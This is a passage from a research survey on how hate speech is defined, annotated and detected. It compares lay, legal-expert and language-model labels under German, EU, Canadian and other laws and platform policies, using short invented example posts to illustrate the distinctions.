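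Even the figure of 20 overstates how many papers asked annotators to label intent, because a paper could qualify without doing so. The survey includes Davidson and colleagues' dataset, presumably because their definition covers language meant to humiliate. Their crowdworkers saw only the tweet, so they had to guess what its author meant from the words they were judging.

Software has the same problem. In the survey's example, a program called ToxicBERT treats "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. Of 168 papers on detection methods, only 16 used information about the user, and two took account of the platform's policy or rules.

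An annotator can't observe intent, but can often judge a post's apparent purpose. The options might be attacking a group, reporting an attack, joking, reclaiming a slur and "cannot tell". Without the last option, annotators would have to guess when the purpose is unclear. The survey also suggests that platforms could ask users about their purpose before they post. This would help careful users who are quoting someone else, but a bigot could falsely select "raising awareness".

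Wang, Koneru and colleagues warn that extra context may lower agreement between annotators, since people interpret it differently. In the larger Wikipedia experiment, agreement was only slightly lower with context, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 compared with 0.72 without it. The risk is probably greater when annotators judge intent, which requires more guesswork than toxicity.

### Harm is a forecast

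Some datasets record how serious a post is. *ConvAbuse* (2021) labels conversations between people and chatbots for severity, as well as for the type of abuse, its target and its directness. The scale in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus also reflects severity. Latent Hatred, the dataset that Brook and Markov used, has separate categories for threats and incitement to violence.

These labels describe what a post expresses, not what is likely to happen because of it. Sang and Stanton came closer to measuring likely consequences when they had people rate posts on statements such as "This post could cause a public safety problem". But the raters had no information about the audience or the place, so their answers measured how alarming the posts sounded.

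The likelihood that a post will lead to violence depends on more than its words. Suppose that people in ten towns each post P2 ("Group A are vermin"), and that in one of the towns someone attacks a member of Group A that evening. Because the posts are identical, a classifier given only the text has to score all ten the same, and the most accurate score it could give is 10%. Even that figure assumes the post contributed to the attack, when the attacker may never have read it.

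Under the Rabat Plan, incitement can be a crime even if nobody acts on it, so a court judges how likely the speech was to lead to action at the time it was made. A forecast of violence can likewise be right even if none follows, so an annotator who labelled posts by looking up later violence would be recording what happened rather than how likely it was.

Forecasters such as meteorologists normally improve by checking their predictions. That is very difficult when predicting whether posts will lead to attacks, because attacks are rare compared with posts. To distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 2 in 10,000, a platform would need to leave up around 100,000 comparable posts and find out what followed each one. If it removes a post and no attack follows, it can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the removal prevented an attack.

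A dataset should therefore label severity and likelihood separately. Annotators can judge from the text how bad the harm would be if someone acted on it. To judge how likely that harm is, they also need local knowledge and a date, and their label is no longer valid once the situation changes.

### Two posts in three settings

The table below shows P2 and P5 in three settings each. It uses the broad definition from earlier, which counts insults as hate speech but exempts people who report or reclaim abuse.

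| Post | Speaker and setting | Hateful? | Risk of violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P2:** "Group A are vermin." | An unknown user with 40 followers, in a peaceful month | Yes | Very low |
| **P2** | A member of Group A, mocking a newspaper headline among friends | No | Very low |
| **P2** | A regional governor with a million followers, the day after an arson attack on a Group A hostel | Yes | High |
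| **P5:** "A man on the bus called us vermin today." | A member of Group A, writing to friends | No | Very low |
| **P5** | A member of Group A who campaigns against racism, writing to a million followers | No | Low |
| **P5** | The leader of an armed gang from Group A, adding the man's photograph and his bus stop | No | High, for the man |

P2 has the same text in all three rows, but the second speaker changes whether it is hateful and the third changes how dangerous it is. A single label can't record both, so if posts are labeled only as "hateful", the governor's post gets the same label as the one from the user with 40 followers.

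The last row shows why harm needs its own label. The gang leader's post doesn't demean anyone for belonging to a group, so a hate speech classifier should not flag it, even though it may get someone killed. The campaigner's post reaches far more people but is much less dangerous, so reach alone is a poor measure of risk.

Nearly all of Benesch's factors suggest that the governor's post is dangerous. The speaker is influential, the audience is frightened or angry, there has been recent violence, and the post uses a dehumanising word. Under the Rabat Plan, a court would still need to establish that the governor intended to incite discrimination, hostility or violence. In the US the post would very probably be protected speech.

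### Privacy and equal treatment

The obvious objection is that annotators would need to know far too much about people. To exempt members of Group A who reclaim a slur, a platform might keep a record of who belongs to Group A. Members would gain only permission to use a word, and if Group A is a persecuted minority, its enemies would want to steal the record or a hostile government would demand it.

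Having a program infer race from dialect, roughly as the priming experiment did, is hardly better. It would miss Black users who write in standard English and benefit outsiders who imitate the dialect. Its mistakes would also affect people who never agreed to be classified.

There is also a fairness objection. If two people post the same sentence and only one loses an account because of their race or religion, the platform seems to be doing what its own policy condemns. The best reply is that the two may not have done the same thing. A rule against using a slur to demean people applies to everyone, and the speaker's identity is only evidence of how they used it. This reply is convincing for P2 in the second setting, where the thread makes the mockery clear, but less convincing when a platform has no evidence except identity, because identity alone then determines who may say the word.

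Annotating without any speaker data also risks unequal treatment. The Rabat Plan warns that governments often fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. Annotators who know nothing about a speaker can make a similar mistake on a smaller scale, by marking posts as hate speech because of their dialect or by mislabelling P5.

Most of the information useful to annotators is less sensitive than group membership. Who holds the office of governor is public, view counts needn't identify anyone, and other users can already see the thread. In P5, the word "us" indicates the author's group membership. Annotators can use what people choose to disclose and consider how a post uses a word, without looking up who wrote it. They will still mislabel some reclaimed slurs when the thread doesn't show how the word is meant. Letting authors appeal, and choose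 how much to explain, is a safer way to correct those errors than keeping a database of users' ethnicity.

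## How legal experts relabel posts called hateful

Several teams of researchers have taken posts that annotators called hateful and asked people with legal training whether each one would break a particular law. The resulting legal labels can differ from the original labels in either direction. Most posts that annotators consider hateful are lawful, even in countries with hate speech laws, but the share depends heavily on how the researchers chose the posts and counted the experts' votes.

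### A statute as a series of questions

Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, started with the EU Framework Decision on incitement to hatred or violence. They turned its definition into a decision tree:

```
Does the post refer to a group, or to a person as a member of one?
├─ no  → not punishable
└─ yes → Is the group defined by race, colour, religion, descent,
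         or national or ethnic origin?
         ├─ no  → not punishable
         └─ yes → Does the post incite hatred or violence against it?
                  ├─ no  → not punishable
                  └─ yes → punishable
```

The tree leaves out conditions that member states may add, such as a likely disturbance of public order. The Framework Decision doesn't define inciting hatred, so the researchers used the German courts' interpretation. The speaker must intend to create or intensify a hostile attitude toward the group, and contempt alone is not enough.

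Suppose Group A is a religious group. P3, the call to burn down the hostel, is punishable because it incites violence. The label for P2 ("Group A are vermin") depends on whether an annotator sees more in it than contempt. P1 ("Group A people live off our money") is probably not punishable, although one of the paper's examples of inciting hatred makes the same accusation and adds the words "deceitful parasites". P4, the private death threat, would also be labelled "not punishable", because it threatens someone without inciting anyone. In this dataset, that label means only that a post doesn't break this one law, so German prosecutors could still charge the sender with a different crime.

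The researchers first tested whether people without legal training could use such a scheme. They asked German prosecutors to judge 156 invented posts under section 130 of the German Criminal Code, relying on their own expertise. The posts were invented because prosecutors must open an investigation if they see a real punishable post. The prosecutors agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of section 130 agreed very little, while laypeople who answered the separate questions agreed more, both with each other and with the prosecutors. Untrained readers seem to fill the gaps in a statute with their own opinions, much as they do with a one-sentence definition.

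Two paid laypeople then labelled about 1,000 German posts using the tree, and a qualified lawyer labelled 101 of them as a check. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair.

| Question | Two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the post target a listed group? | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Does it incite hatred or violence? | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
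| Hatred only | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Violence only | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Is it punishable? | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The last step involves no interpretation, because the "punishable" label follows automatically from the earlier answers. A disagreement about either the group or the conduct can therefore change the label. The label is also rare, which tends to lower kappa. So Zufall and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. Interpretation matters most in the question about hatred, where the laypeople agreed little more than chance would predict. Those figures depend on very few posts, however, since only 14 in the whole dataset were labeled punishable.

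### How many hateful posts break the law

In an earlier version of the paper, Zufall and colleagues give the final totals as 40 punishable posts and 966 others. The share of punishable posts varied greatly by source.

| Source | Posts | Punishable |
|---|---|---|
| Written by volunteers as examples of incitement to hatred | 157 | 13.5% |
| Found by searching for posts mentioned in court decisions | 80 | 6.2% |
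| Collected by an anti-hate initiative | 88 | 10.2% |
| Tweets labelled as abuse or insult in an earlier dataset | 425 | 0.9% |
| Tweets labelled as neither in that dataset | 250 | 0% |

Nine volunteers tried to write illegal posts, but only about one in seven of their posts was illegal according to the tree. One reason is that their list of targets included women and politicians, whom the Framework Decision doesn't protect. The most common target in the whole dataset was foreigners or migrants, a category the researchers consider too general to count as a national or ethnic group. German law covers more groups, so German prosecutors would probably have found more punishable posts. One post clearly incites violence by calling for left-wing people to be shot, but it isn't punishable under the tree because political opinion is not on the EU's list of protected characteristics.

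Law students in Canada found a similarly low share using different rules. For *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), ten students judged 488 posts from existing English-language datasets against eleven definitions: two offences in the Canadian Criminal Code, four provincial or territorial human rights codes, and the hateful conduct policies of Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Meta and TikTok. At least three students judged each post, which counted as a violation if a majority thought it broke any of the eleven. Only 22 posts (4.5%) counted as violations, and the students marked another 28 as unclear.

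| Source | Posts | Originally labelled hateful | Violate at least one definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (toxic comments on news sites) | 418 | No such label | 10 |
| SBIC (posts from Gab and Twitter) | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| HateXplain | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Implicit Hate Speech, also called Latent Hatred | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| CounterContext (Reddit replies) | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 488 | 33 | 22 |

The paper gives 39 as the total number of posts originally labelled hateful, but its rows add up to 33, as do those in a second breakdown by website. The 4.5% figure is a poor measure of the share of hateful posts that break a rule, because most of the sample came from news comments that nobody had labelled for hate. Among the 70 posts from the other four datasets, the original annotators called 33 hateful and the law students found 12 violations.

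The two largest changes went in opposite directions. Implicit Hate Speech consists mostly of veiled hostility, and the students rejected the hateful label for all nine posts that had it. In one of them, the writer asks how anyone could lend money to "someone who can be deported at will". The team regarded this as discrimination, which they had removed from their definitions after long discussion. In HateXplain, by contrast, the students found at least two violations among posts that the crowdworkers hadn't called hateful. The crowdworkers may have labelled those posts "offensive" instead. Samples of 20 are too small to rank the datasets, but a drop from nine to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

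A post can count as a violation in this study without being illegal. Five of the eleven definitions are platform rules, so a post that broke only TikTok's policy counts the same as one that advocated genocide. Breaking a human rights code usually leads to compensation for the victim, not prison. The share of posts that would be crimes in Canada is therefore at most 4.5% and could be much lower.

None of the 16 hateful posts from Implicit Hate Speech and CounterContext broke any platform's rules, which is also strange because platforms usually ban more than the law does. The students may have read the platforms' rules as strictly as they would a criminal statute. Their agreement, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, was good for this subject but slightly below the minimum Krippendorff considers acceptable.

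### Three experts, three national laws

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, show most clearly how experts disagree, because they publish how the votes divided. They took 100 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled hateful from HatEval, a dataset about immigrants and women. Three volunteers decided whether each tweet was prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. The volunteers were a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law. They spent about three hours reading the statutes and about seven judging the tweets.

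| Law | All three say prosecutable | Two | One | None | Kappa for the three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.12 |
| Italian | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 | 0.31, 0.59, 0.37 |
| UK | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 | 0.39, 0.61, 0.30 |

Under Greek law, all three experts considered 4 of the hateful tweets prosecutable, at least two experts considered 20 prosecutable, and at least one considered 52 prosecutable. The choice of law made much less difference than the level of agreement required. On average, an expert considered 25% of the tweets prosecutable under Greek law, 25% under Italian law and 23% under UK law. The unanimous figures alone therefore understate how often individual experts found hateful tweets illegal.

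One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought that calling for deportation did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third considered when the tweet was posted, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and decided it was prosecutable. The instructions didn't specify whether to use such background knowledge, so the experts disagreed about the task as well as the law.

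Korre and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how hard it is to tell, without context, whether a tweet could incite violence. They call inciting violence the main criterion, but the UK statute they reprint also covers stirring up racial hatred, and the Italian one covers racist propaganda. They also suggest that tweets about gender, which fall outside Italian law, might be punishable in Greece or the UK, but none of the reprinted statutes lists sex as a ground. Some of the labels may therefore reflect misreadings of unfamiliar law rather than reasonable disagreement about it.

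### Prosecutors and moderators

People who apply a law every day seem to agree more. In *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), six prosecutors from a German office for internet crime labelled 351 comments by the kind of offence, if any, that each appeared to constitute. The researchers describe the prosecutors as unanimous but report agreement scores only for the trained students who labelled another 839 comments.

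The researchers sorted the offences into three classes: banned propaganda and symbols, incitement and other threats to public peace, and insult or defamation. The prosecutors found 158 of the 351 comments (45%) lawful and put only 68 in the class that includes incitement to hatred. The researchers had picked or generated 890 of the full dataset's 1,190 comments because they looked illegal, but at least 348 of these turned out to be lawful. (The paper's text gives the total as 1,090, but its figures add up to 1,190.) Students without legal training had supplied many of the original labels.

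In this dataset, prosecutors labeled the comment "Foreigners/Turks/Muslims out!" lawful in Germany when it stands alone. Another comment, which calls a user a "disgusting fat pig", is a criminal insult, although it has nothing to do with a protected characteristic. A hate speech classifier that flagged only the first comment would be right by most working definitions but wrong about both comments under German law.

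Moderators also have trouble applying the law. In *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024) compared their own legal reading of posts with the decisions of a medium-sized German platform and found considerable differences. They believe the platform removed lawful posts as illegal and left illegal ones up, though some of the differences could come from cases on which lawyers would disagree.

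For The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), legal experts assessed comments that had disappeared from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of these comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform. The think tank, which campaigns for free speech, suggests that removing too much may be a bigger problem than removing too little.

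The figures don't establish that, because the study couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment, and some deleted comments were spam. Platforms may also remove lawful insults under their own rules. Measuring how much illegal speech platforms miss would require checking the comments that stayed up.

### What a perfect detector would find

These results limit how useful a hate speech detector can be for finding illegal posts. Suppose 500 posts on a platform are hateful in the broad sense and 25 of those are unlawful. A perfect hate speech detector flags exactly the 500 hateful posts. It catches every unlawful post, so its recall for unlawful posts is 100%. Its precision is 25 / 500 = 5%, because the other 475 flagged posts are lawful.

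Better training can't raise that 5%, because the detector already makes no mistakes about hate speech. Its precision for unlawfulness is the share of hateful posts that are unlawful. With the majority votes of Korre and colleagues' experts, the same calculation would give 19% to 25%, so at least three in four flagged posts would still be lawful.

The detector's recall is perfect only if every unlawful post is hateful. If the platform also has 10 death threats that mention no group, the detector misses them all, and its recall falls to 25 / 35, or about 71%. Lawyers could check the 500 flagged posts by hand, but that would take about 35 hours at the pace of Korre and colleagues' experts, and the lawyers still wouldn't see the 10 threats.

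### Training programs on legal labels

A developer could instead train a program directly on legal labels. The main obstacle is the shortage of unlawful examples. Zufall and colleagues trained a small German language model to predict the "punishable" label, and it reached a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. When they trained a separate model for each question and combined the answers using the tree, precision fell to 0.41 and recall rose to 0.43.

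If 40 posts were punishable, the direct method would catch about 11 and raise 5 false alarms, while the tree would catch about 17 and raise 25 false alarms. The tree suits a platform that can afford human reviewers, who can see which answer led to each flag. It is again weakest on hatred, where the model's F1 was 0.11, compared with 0.72 for violence. The direct model flagged a post that only repeated the word "DEPORT" and missed a chant about building a metro from Jerusalem to Auschwitz.

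Luo and colleagues tested general-purpose models. GPT-4, now long superseded, did best. To get more violations, the researchers had the law students edit harmless posts until the posts violated a definition, then added obviously harmless posts. GPT-4 chose correctly between "violates", "does not violate" and "unclear" 92.5% of the time. But about 91% of the posts did not violate anything, so a program that always answered "does not violate" would have done almost as well. GPT-4's F1, averaged over the three answers, was only 0.41. Its explanations were also unreliable. For example, it cited the offence of advocating genocide for a post that called women objects.

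The models in Korre and colleagues' study had to predict how many of the three experts would call a tweet prosecutable. The best small models, tested on each tweet after training on the other 99, were off by an average of 0.44 to 0.54 experts, depending on the country. Always answering "none" would have been off by 0.68 to 0.76. Two larger models, Qwen2 and Llama 3, did worse than that when given no examples, with errors of 1.26 to 1.84. Adding the text of the law to the prompt reduced the error in three of six cases and increased it in the other three. When the researchers used Qwen2 to label more tweets and trained the small models on those, every small model got worse.

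Kums and colleagues got better results when they gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model ten labelled comments similar to the one it had to classify. The model was right 83% of the time, but only 60% when the prompt also described the classes. Examples of prosecutors' decisions may help a model more than a summary of the offences, much as they do human annotators.

### Using these results in the United States

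None of these studies uses US law. Zufall and colleagues rule it out as a basis for a detector because it has no offence of hate speech. A lawyer could still label posts using the US tests for incitement and true threats, but there appears to be no public dataset that does so. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) offers one of the closest. Its coders labelled 243 of 30,000 posts as violent by majority vote. The share was 1.56% on Parler, a platform with little moderation, and 0.12% on Reddit. The coders used their own category of "violent" rather than a legal one, though they sometimes struggled to decide whether a post amounted to an actual threat of force.

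The European and Canadian percentages therefore can't be used as estimates for the US, or even as upper limits. They are probably too high for incitement. For example, "Still too few synagogues on fire" is punishable under the EU tree, but it is very likely protected speech in the US because it doesn't call for an imminent act. The percentages may be too low for threats, because the tree excludes threats that don't incite anyone and threats against people outside the listed groups.

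Researchers could reuse some of the existing labels to build a US dataset. The 120 posts that Zufall and colleagues' annotators marked as inciting violence are obvious candidates for the incitement label, although the real posts are not public for privacy reasons. The comments collected by Kums and colleagues are public and include explicit threats, such as one that tells a user "we'll get you". A US lawyer could rule out some of these posts from the text alone, but would need other evidence to label any of them "unlawful".

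## How language models apply legal and platform definitions

A developer with only a few dozen unlawful posts to train on can skip training and put the text of the law into a language model's prompt. Platforms can do the same with their own rules.

### From labels to written policies

A classifier trained on labelled posts never receives the policy that its annotators followed. It has to infer the policy from similarities between posts that share a label, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier.

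*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a developer combines an instruction, a policy and a post into one prompt, from which the model estimates the probability that the post violates the policy. The developer still chooses the threshold for acting on that estimate. Because the prompt includes the policy, a prompted model would have needed only the new text when Meta rewrote its rules in January 2025.

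A definition written into the prompt is also easier to check. *Alignment Inertia* (2026), a study of whether models can override what they learned in training, uses two opposite policies. The permissive one removes a post only if it explicitly dehumanises people over a protected characteristic. The restrictive one removes anything derogatory or disrespectful toward anyone, "regardless of intent". Both policies remove P2 ("Group A are vermin"), but only the restrictive one removes P1 ("Group A people live off our money").

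The five running examples also show the weak points of these policies. Read literally, the permissive policy leaves up P4, the death threat, because a threat need not dehumanise anyone, so a platform would need a separate rule for threats. The restrictive policy removes P5, in which a member of Group A reports an insult, because it contains a derogatory word. A developer can correct either policy's wording in minutes, but the same mistake spread across 20,000 labels is much harder to find.

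The definition in the prompt may differ from the one used to label the test data. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) prints the definitions used in its prompts. The one for Davidson and colleagues' dataset includes a list of attributes, such as race and gender, that the original definition lacks. The crowdworkers who labelled that dataset tended to call sexist slurs offensive rather than hateful. A model that follows the new definition might call them hateful, and its answer would be scored as wrong even though it applied its instructions correctly.

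### Models without a definition

If the prompt contains no definition, the model has to use the notion of hate speech it acquired in training. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) includes the definitions that ChatGPT and Gemini gave when asked. ChatGPT's definition refers to "immutable" characteristics and Gemini's to things people "can't control", yet both list religion, which people can change.

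Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested how much these built-in notions differ. They deliberately gave no definition to the seven systems they tested, all from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, the dedicated moderation tools of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API. The test sentences came from a template that combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to act against the group. The systems scored the resulting 958,500 hostile sentences from 0 to 1. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences that contained slurs.

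Mistral's moderation tool gave an average score of 0.94, while Perspective gave 0.51. For sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.94 for Mistral's. The raw scores exaggerate the disagreement because each system has its own scale. Mistral's tool flags text as hateful above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so only OpenAI's would flag text that scored 0.5 on both. In addition, Perspective measures toxicity rather than hate speech.

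Some of the remaining disagreement is about the definition of hate speech. "Woke people" are not a protected group under most policies, so a system may be right to give attacks on them a low score. Scores also differed for friendly sentences that contain a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences at least 0.86 and OpenAI's moderation tool at most 0.14. Claude's high scores fit Warner and Hirschberg's definition, which treats a slur as hateful unless the context suggests otherwise, while OpenAI's low scores fit the instruction Davidson and colleagues gave their annotators that no word is hateful by itself.

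Mistral's tool gave positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members a hate speech score above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. A platform that switched from one tool to the other without a written definition of hate speech would therefore change its policy unintentionally.

According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes are extending the work to compare the systems with US legal definitions of unprotected speech. Their template sentences can test whether a system detects a call to action, but not whether it detects incitement, because an invented sentence has no audience or date.

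### Giving models German law

Germany's incitement offence, section 130(1) of the criminal code, has become the main test of whether models can apply a legal definition. In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) tested four models from 2024 on the 150 publicly available invented posts from Zufall and colleagues' dataset, each labelled by three legal experts. They varied how much law the prompt contained, from the constitution's article on free speech down to examples from decided cases. They wrote six versions of each prompt and averaged the results, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers.

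The table shows each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Legal material in the prompt | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 | Phi-3 | Qwen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech article, name only | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Free speech article, full text | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Section 130, number only | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Section 130, full text | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
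| Section 130 as separate questions | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Questions plus courts' definitions | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Questions, definitions and examples | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The experts agreed with one another at 0.79. Laypeople reached 0.48 when they worked through separate questions and 0.31 when they had only the text of the law. The best model score was 0.41, reached by two models that had received only the name or number of a provision.

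These models did not necessarily know the law by heart. The researchers also asked about sections of the code that have nothing to do with incitement or don't exist. When they asked Command R+ about section 123, which covers trespass, its answers matched the experts' incitement labels better (0.52) than when they asked about section 130 (0.32). The section number evidently made little difference, and the model was flagging posts that sounded hateful. When the prompt contained the full text of an irrelevant section instead of just its number, Command R+'s agreement with the incitement labels fell almost to zero, as it should, but Qwen 2's fell much less.

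At the constitutional level, the researchers asked whether each post was covered by freedom of expression and, separately, whether it was punishable under section 130. They counted "yes" to both or "no" to both as a contradiction. Command R+ contradicted itself on 60% of the posts when given only the names of the provisions. That figure is probably too high, because "no" to both can be correct. For example, P4 isn't protected expression, but as a threat to one person it may fall under a different section of the code.

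On the separate questions, Qwen 2 did fairly well at recognising calls for violence (kappa up to 0.68) and identifying the group under attack (0.51). Neither of the two models examined in detail exceeded a kappa of 0.05 on inciting hatred, even with the courts' definition in the prompt. That definition excludes mere contempt but doesn't specify where contempt ends. Zufall and colleagues' lay annotators had failed on the same question.

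Adding examples without definitions gave poor results, partly because the models often refused to answer when the prompt contained more hate speech. The test was small and used only invented posts.

### Splitting the law into steps

If a model can answer some legal questions but not others, dividing the task might at least show where it goes wrong. Ludwig and Altmann (2025) tried this in *Munich_Z@GermEval Shared Task 2025*, on a related problem from GermEval, a German competition for language software. The task was to sort tweets into calls to overthrow the government, agitation against the democratic order, legitimate criticism and everything else. They used 200 tweets and three models from 2024 and 2025, Phi-4, Qwen 3 and Command R+.

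The models' average F1 was at most 0.41 when the prompt contained only the competition's definitions. Splitting the task into a fixed chain of questions raised the best result to 0.49, and telling the model to reason step by step in its own way raised it to 0.56. Adding worked examples gave the best score, 0.57. The competition's winner scored 0.71, but on different tweets, so the gap is approximate.

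The models were worst at recognising calls to overthrow the government, getting only 26% right. About 64% of the tweets in this category that every model got wrong demanded the removal of the chancellor or the governing party with no sign of the force that the definition requires. The models may have applied the definition better than the annotators did on those tweets. They were more clearly wrong about violent tweets that weren't aimed at the state, such as "Someone should shoot him!"

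Asking the questions separately doesn't help if the model's answers don't determine the result. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) lets an ordinary program combine the answers. A lawyer first draws the statute as a tree, and the model answers only the yes-or-no questions at the ends of its branches. A simplified tree for the first part of section 130(1) is:

```
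punishable = (incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures)
         AND suited to disturbing the public peace
         AND (targets a listed group OR a section of the population
              OR a person for belonging to one)
```

In the paper's example, a post calls Germans a subhuman race who should be "wiped out and replaced". The post calls for violence, and Germans count as a protected group. But on von Cossel's reading, an attack on the majority can't disturb the public peace in the required sense, so the program returns "not punishable". A model given the whole law at once could easily let the first two answers outweigh the third.

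Von Cossel tested six models on the 868 posts in Zufall and colleagues' dataset that both lay annotators labelled the same way. He compared the tree with a long prompt containing the same legal material and steps in prose, and with a bare question about section 130.

| Model | Tree: precision / recall | Long prompt | Bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
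| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

Without the tree, the models caught nearly every punishable post but were wrong about most of the posts they flagged. Many models flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which a different subsection covers. The tree more than doubled precision for GPT-4o and o1 and lowered recall modestly. The abstract's precision range of 0.80 to 0.86 covers only the best three of the six models. GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the punishable posts when it used the tree, because one wrong "no" on a required element clears the post.

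There are three reasons to be cautious about these results. The labels come from laypeople's answers to separate legal questions, combined by a fixed rule, so a program built the same way has an advantage. The scores also imply about 78 punishable posts among the 868, roughly twice the 40 that Zufall and colleagues counted in the whole dataset, so the two studies must have derived the label differently. Finally, von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, and the experiments used a commercial version of the software.

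### Insult and defamation

GermEval 2026 included a task on the German offences of insult, defamation and intentional defamation, which don't require a link to a protected characteristic. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) tested Qwen3.5, EuroLLM, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two versions of Gemma 4 on 3,263 labelled tweets, about 13% of which were criminally relevant.

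The best prompted model, the larger Gemma 4, reached an average F1 of 0.754 with a fixed set of eight examples. With examples chosen separately for each tweet, its best score was 0.733, with a precision of 0.445 and a recall of 0.74. At those rates, in 1,000 such tweets, 130 of them criminal, it would correctly flag 96, miss 34 and wrongly flag about 120. A program that copied the label of the most similar training tweet scored 0.644, better than most runs of the three smaller or weaker open models.

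More legal detail usually helped here, unlike in Ludwig and colleagues' test. Average F1 across the four open models rose from 0.53 when the researchers gave only the names of the offences to 0.59 when they asked six legal questions one at a time. The newer models may be better at using the detail, but the labels also came from the same six questions, which may explain some of the gain. The choice of model still mattered far more than the prompt.

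With the six questions, Gnadt and colleagues can find insults but not false accusations, which are the main subject of two of the three offences. If a tweet makes a factual claim, the scheme stops without a decision, because a court would need evidence about whether the claim is true. They treat undecided tweets as not punishable.

Gnadt and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 4 on the labelled tweets, and it remained competitive with the prompted models. It scored 0.741, and about 70% of the tweets it flagged were criminal, but it missed 57% of the criminal tweets. Because it misses so many, they consider it less suitable for selecting posts for human review and recommend the prompted models instead.

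### Platform policies written for machines

Platforms, unlike courts, can rewrite a rule until models apply it consistently. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this at Cisco in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They replaced one-paragraph definitions of hate speech, harassment and non-violent crime with long documents that contain required elements, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document has more than 300 lines. When models from different companies disagreed about a conversation, an AI system found the ambiguous passage in the definition and proposed a correction, which a person accepted or rejected.

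The study then tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real ChatGPT conversations that hadn't been used for the revisions. The largest improvement was in detecting intent to harass, where disagreement between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus 4.6 fell from 22.9 conversations per 1,000 to 0.4, a 57-fold reduction. For hateful content, disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 fell from 12.1 to 1.9 per 1,000. Between Gemini and Opus 4.6 it fell only from 2.5 to 1.7, which could be chance. Agreement on hate speech improved less because the short definition, with its link to protected characteristics, was already enough to decide most cases.

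Like raw agreement between annotators, these rates make the models look more consistent than they are, because hateful conversations are rare. Suppose two models each flag three conversations in 1,000 but agree on only two of them. They disagree on 2 conversations in 1,000, but each model does not flag a third of those the other flagged.

Human annotators also received the long documents. Three people were not unanimous about hateful intent in about nine of 392 test conversations (23 per 1,000), and three leading models in about five (13.5 per 1,000). The difference was much larger for non-violent crime, at 301 per 1,000 for people and 84 for models, partly because annotators filed conversations under a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition they were given.

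Most of the remaining disagreements between models were over cases where two parts of the document conflict. In at least 20, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational use, and each model could cite a passage that supported its answer. Adding text can create such conflicts as well as settle them, and P5 could cause the same one.

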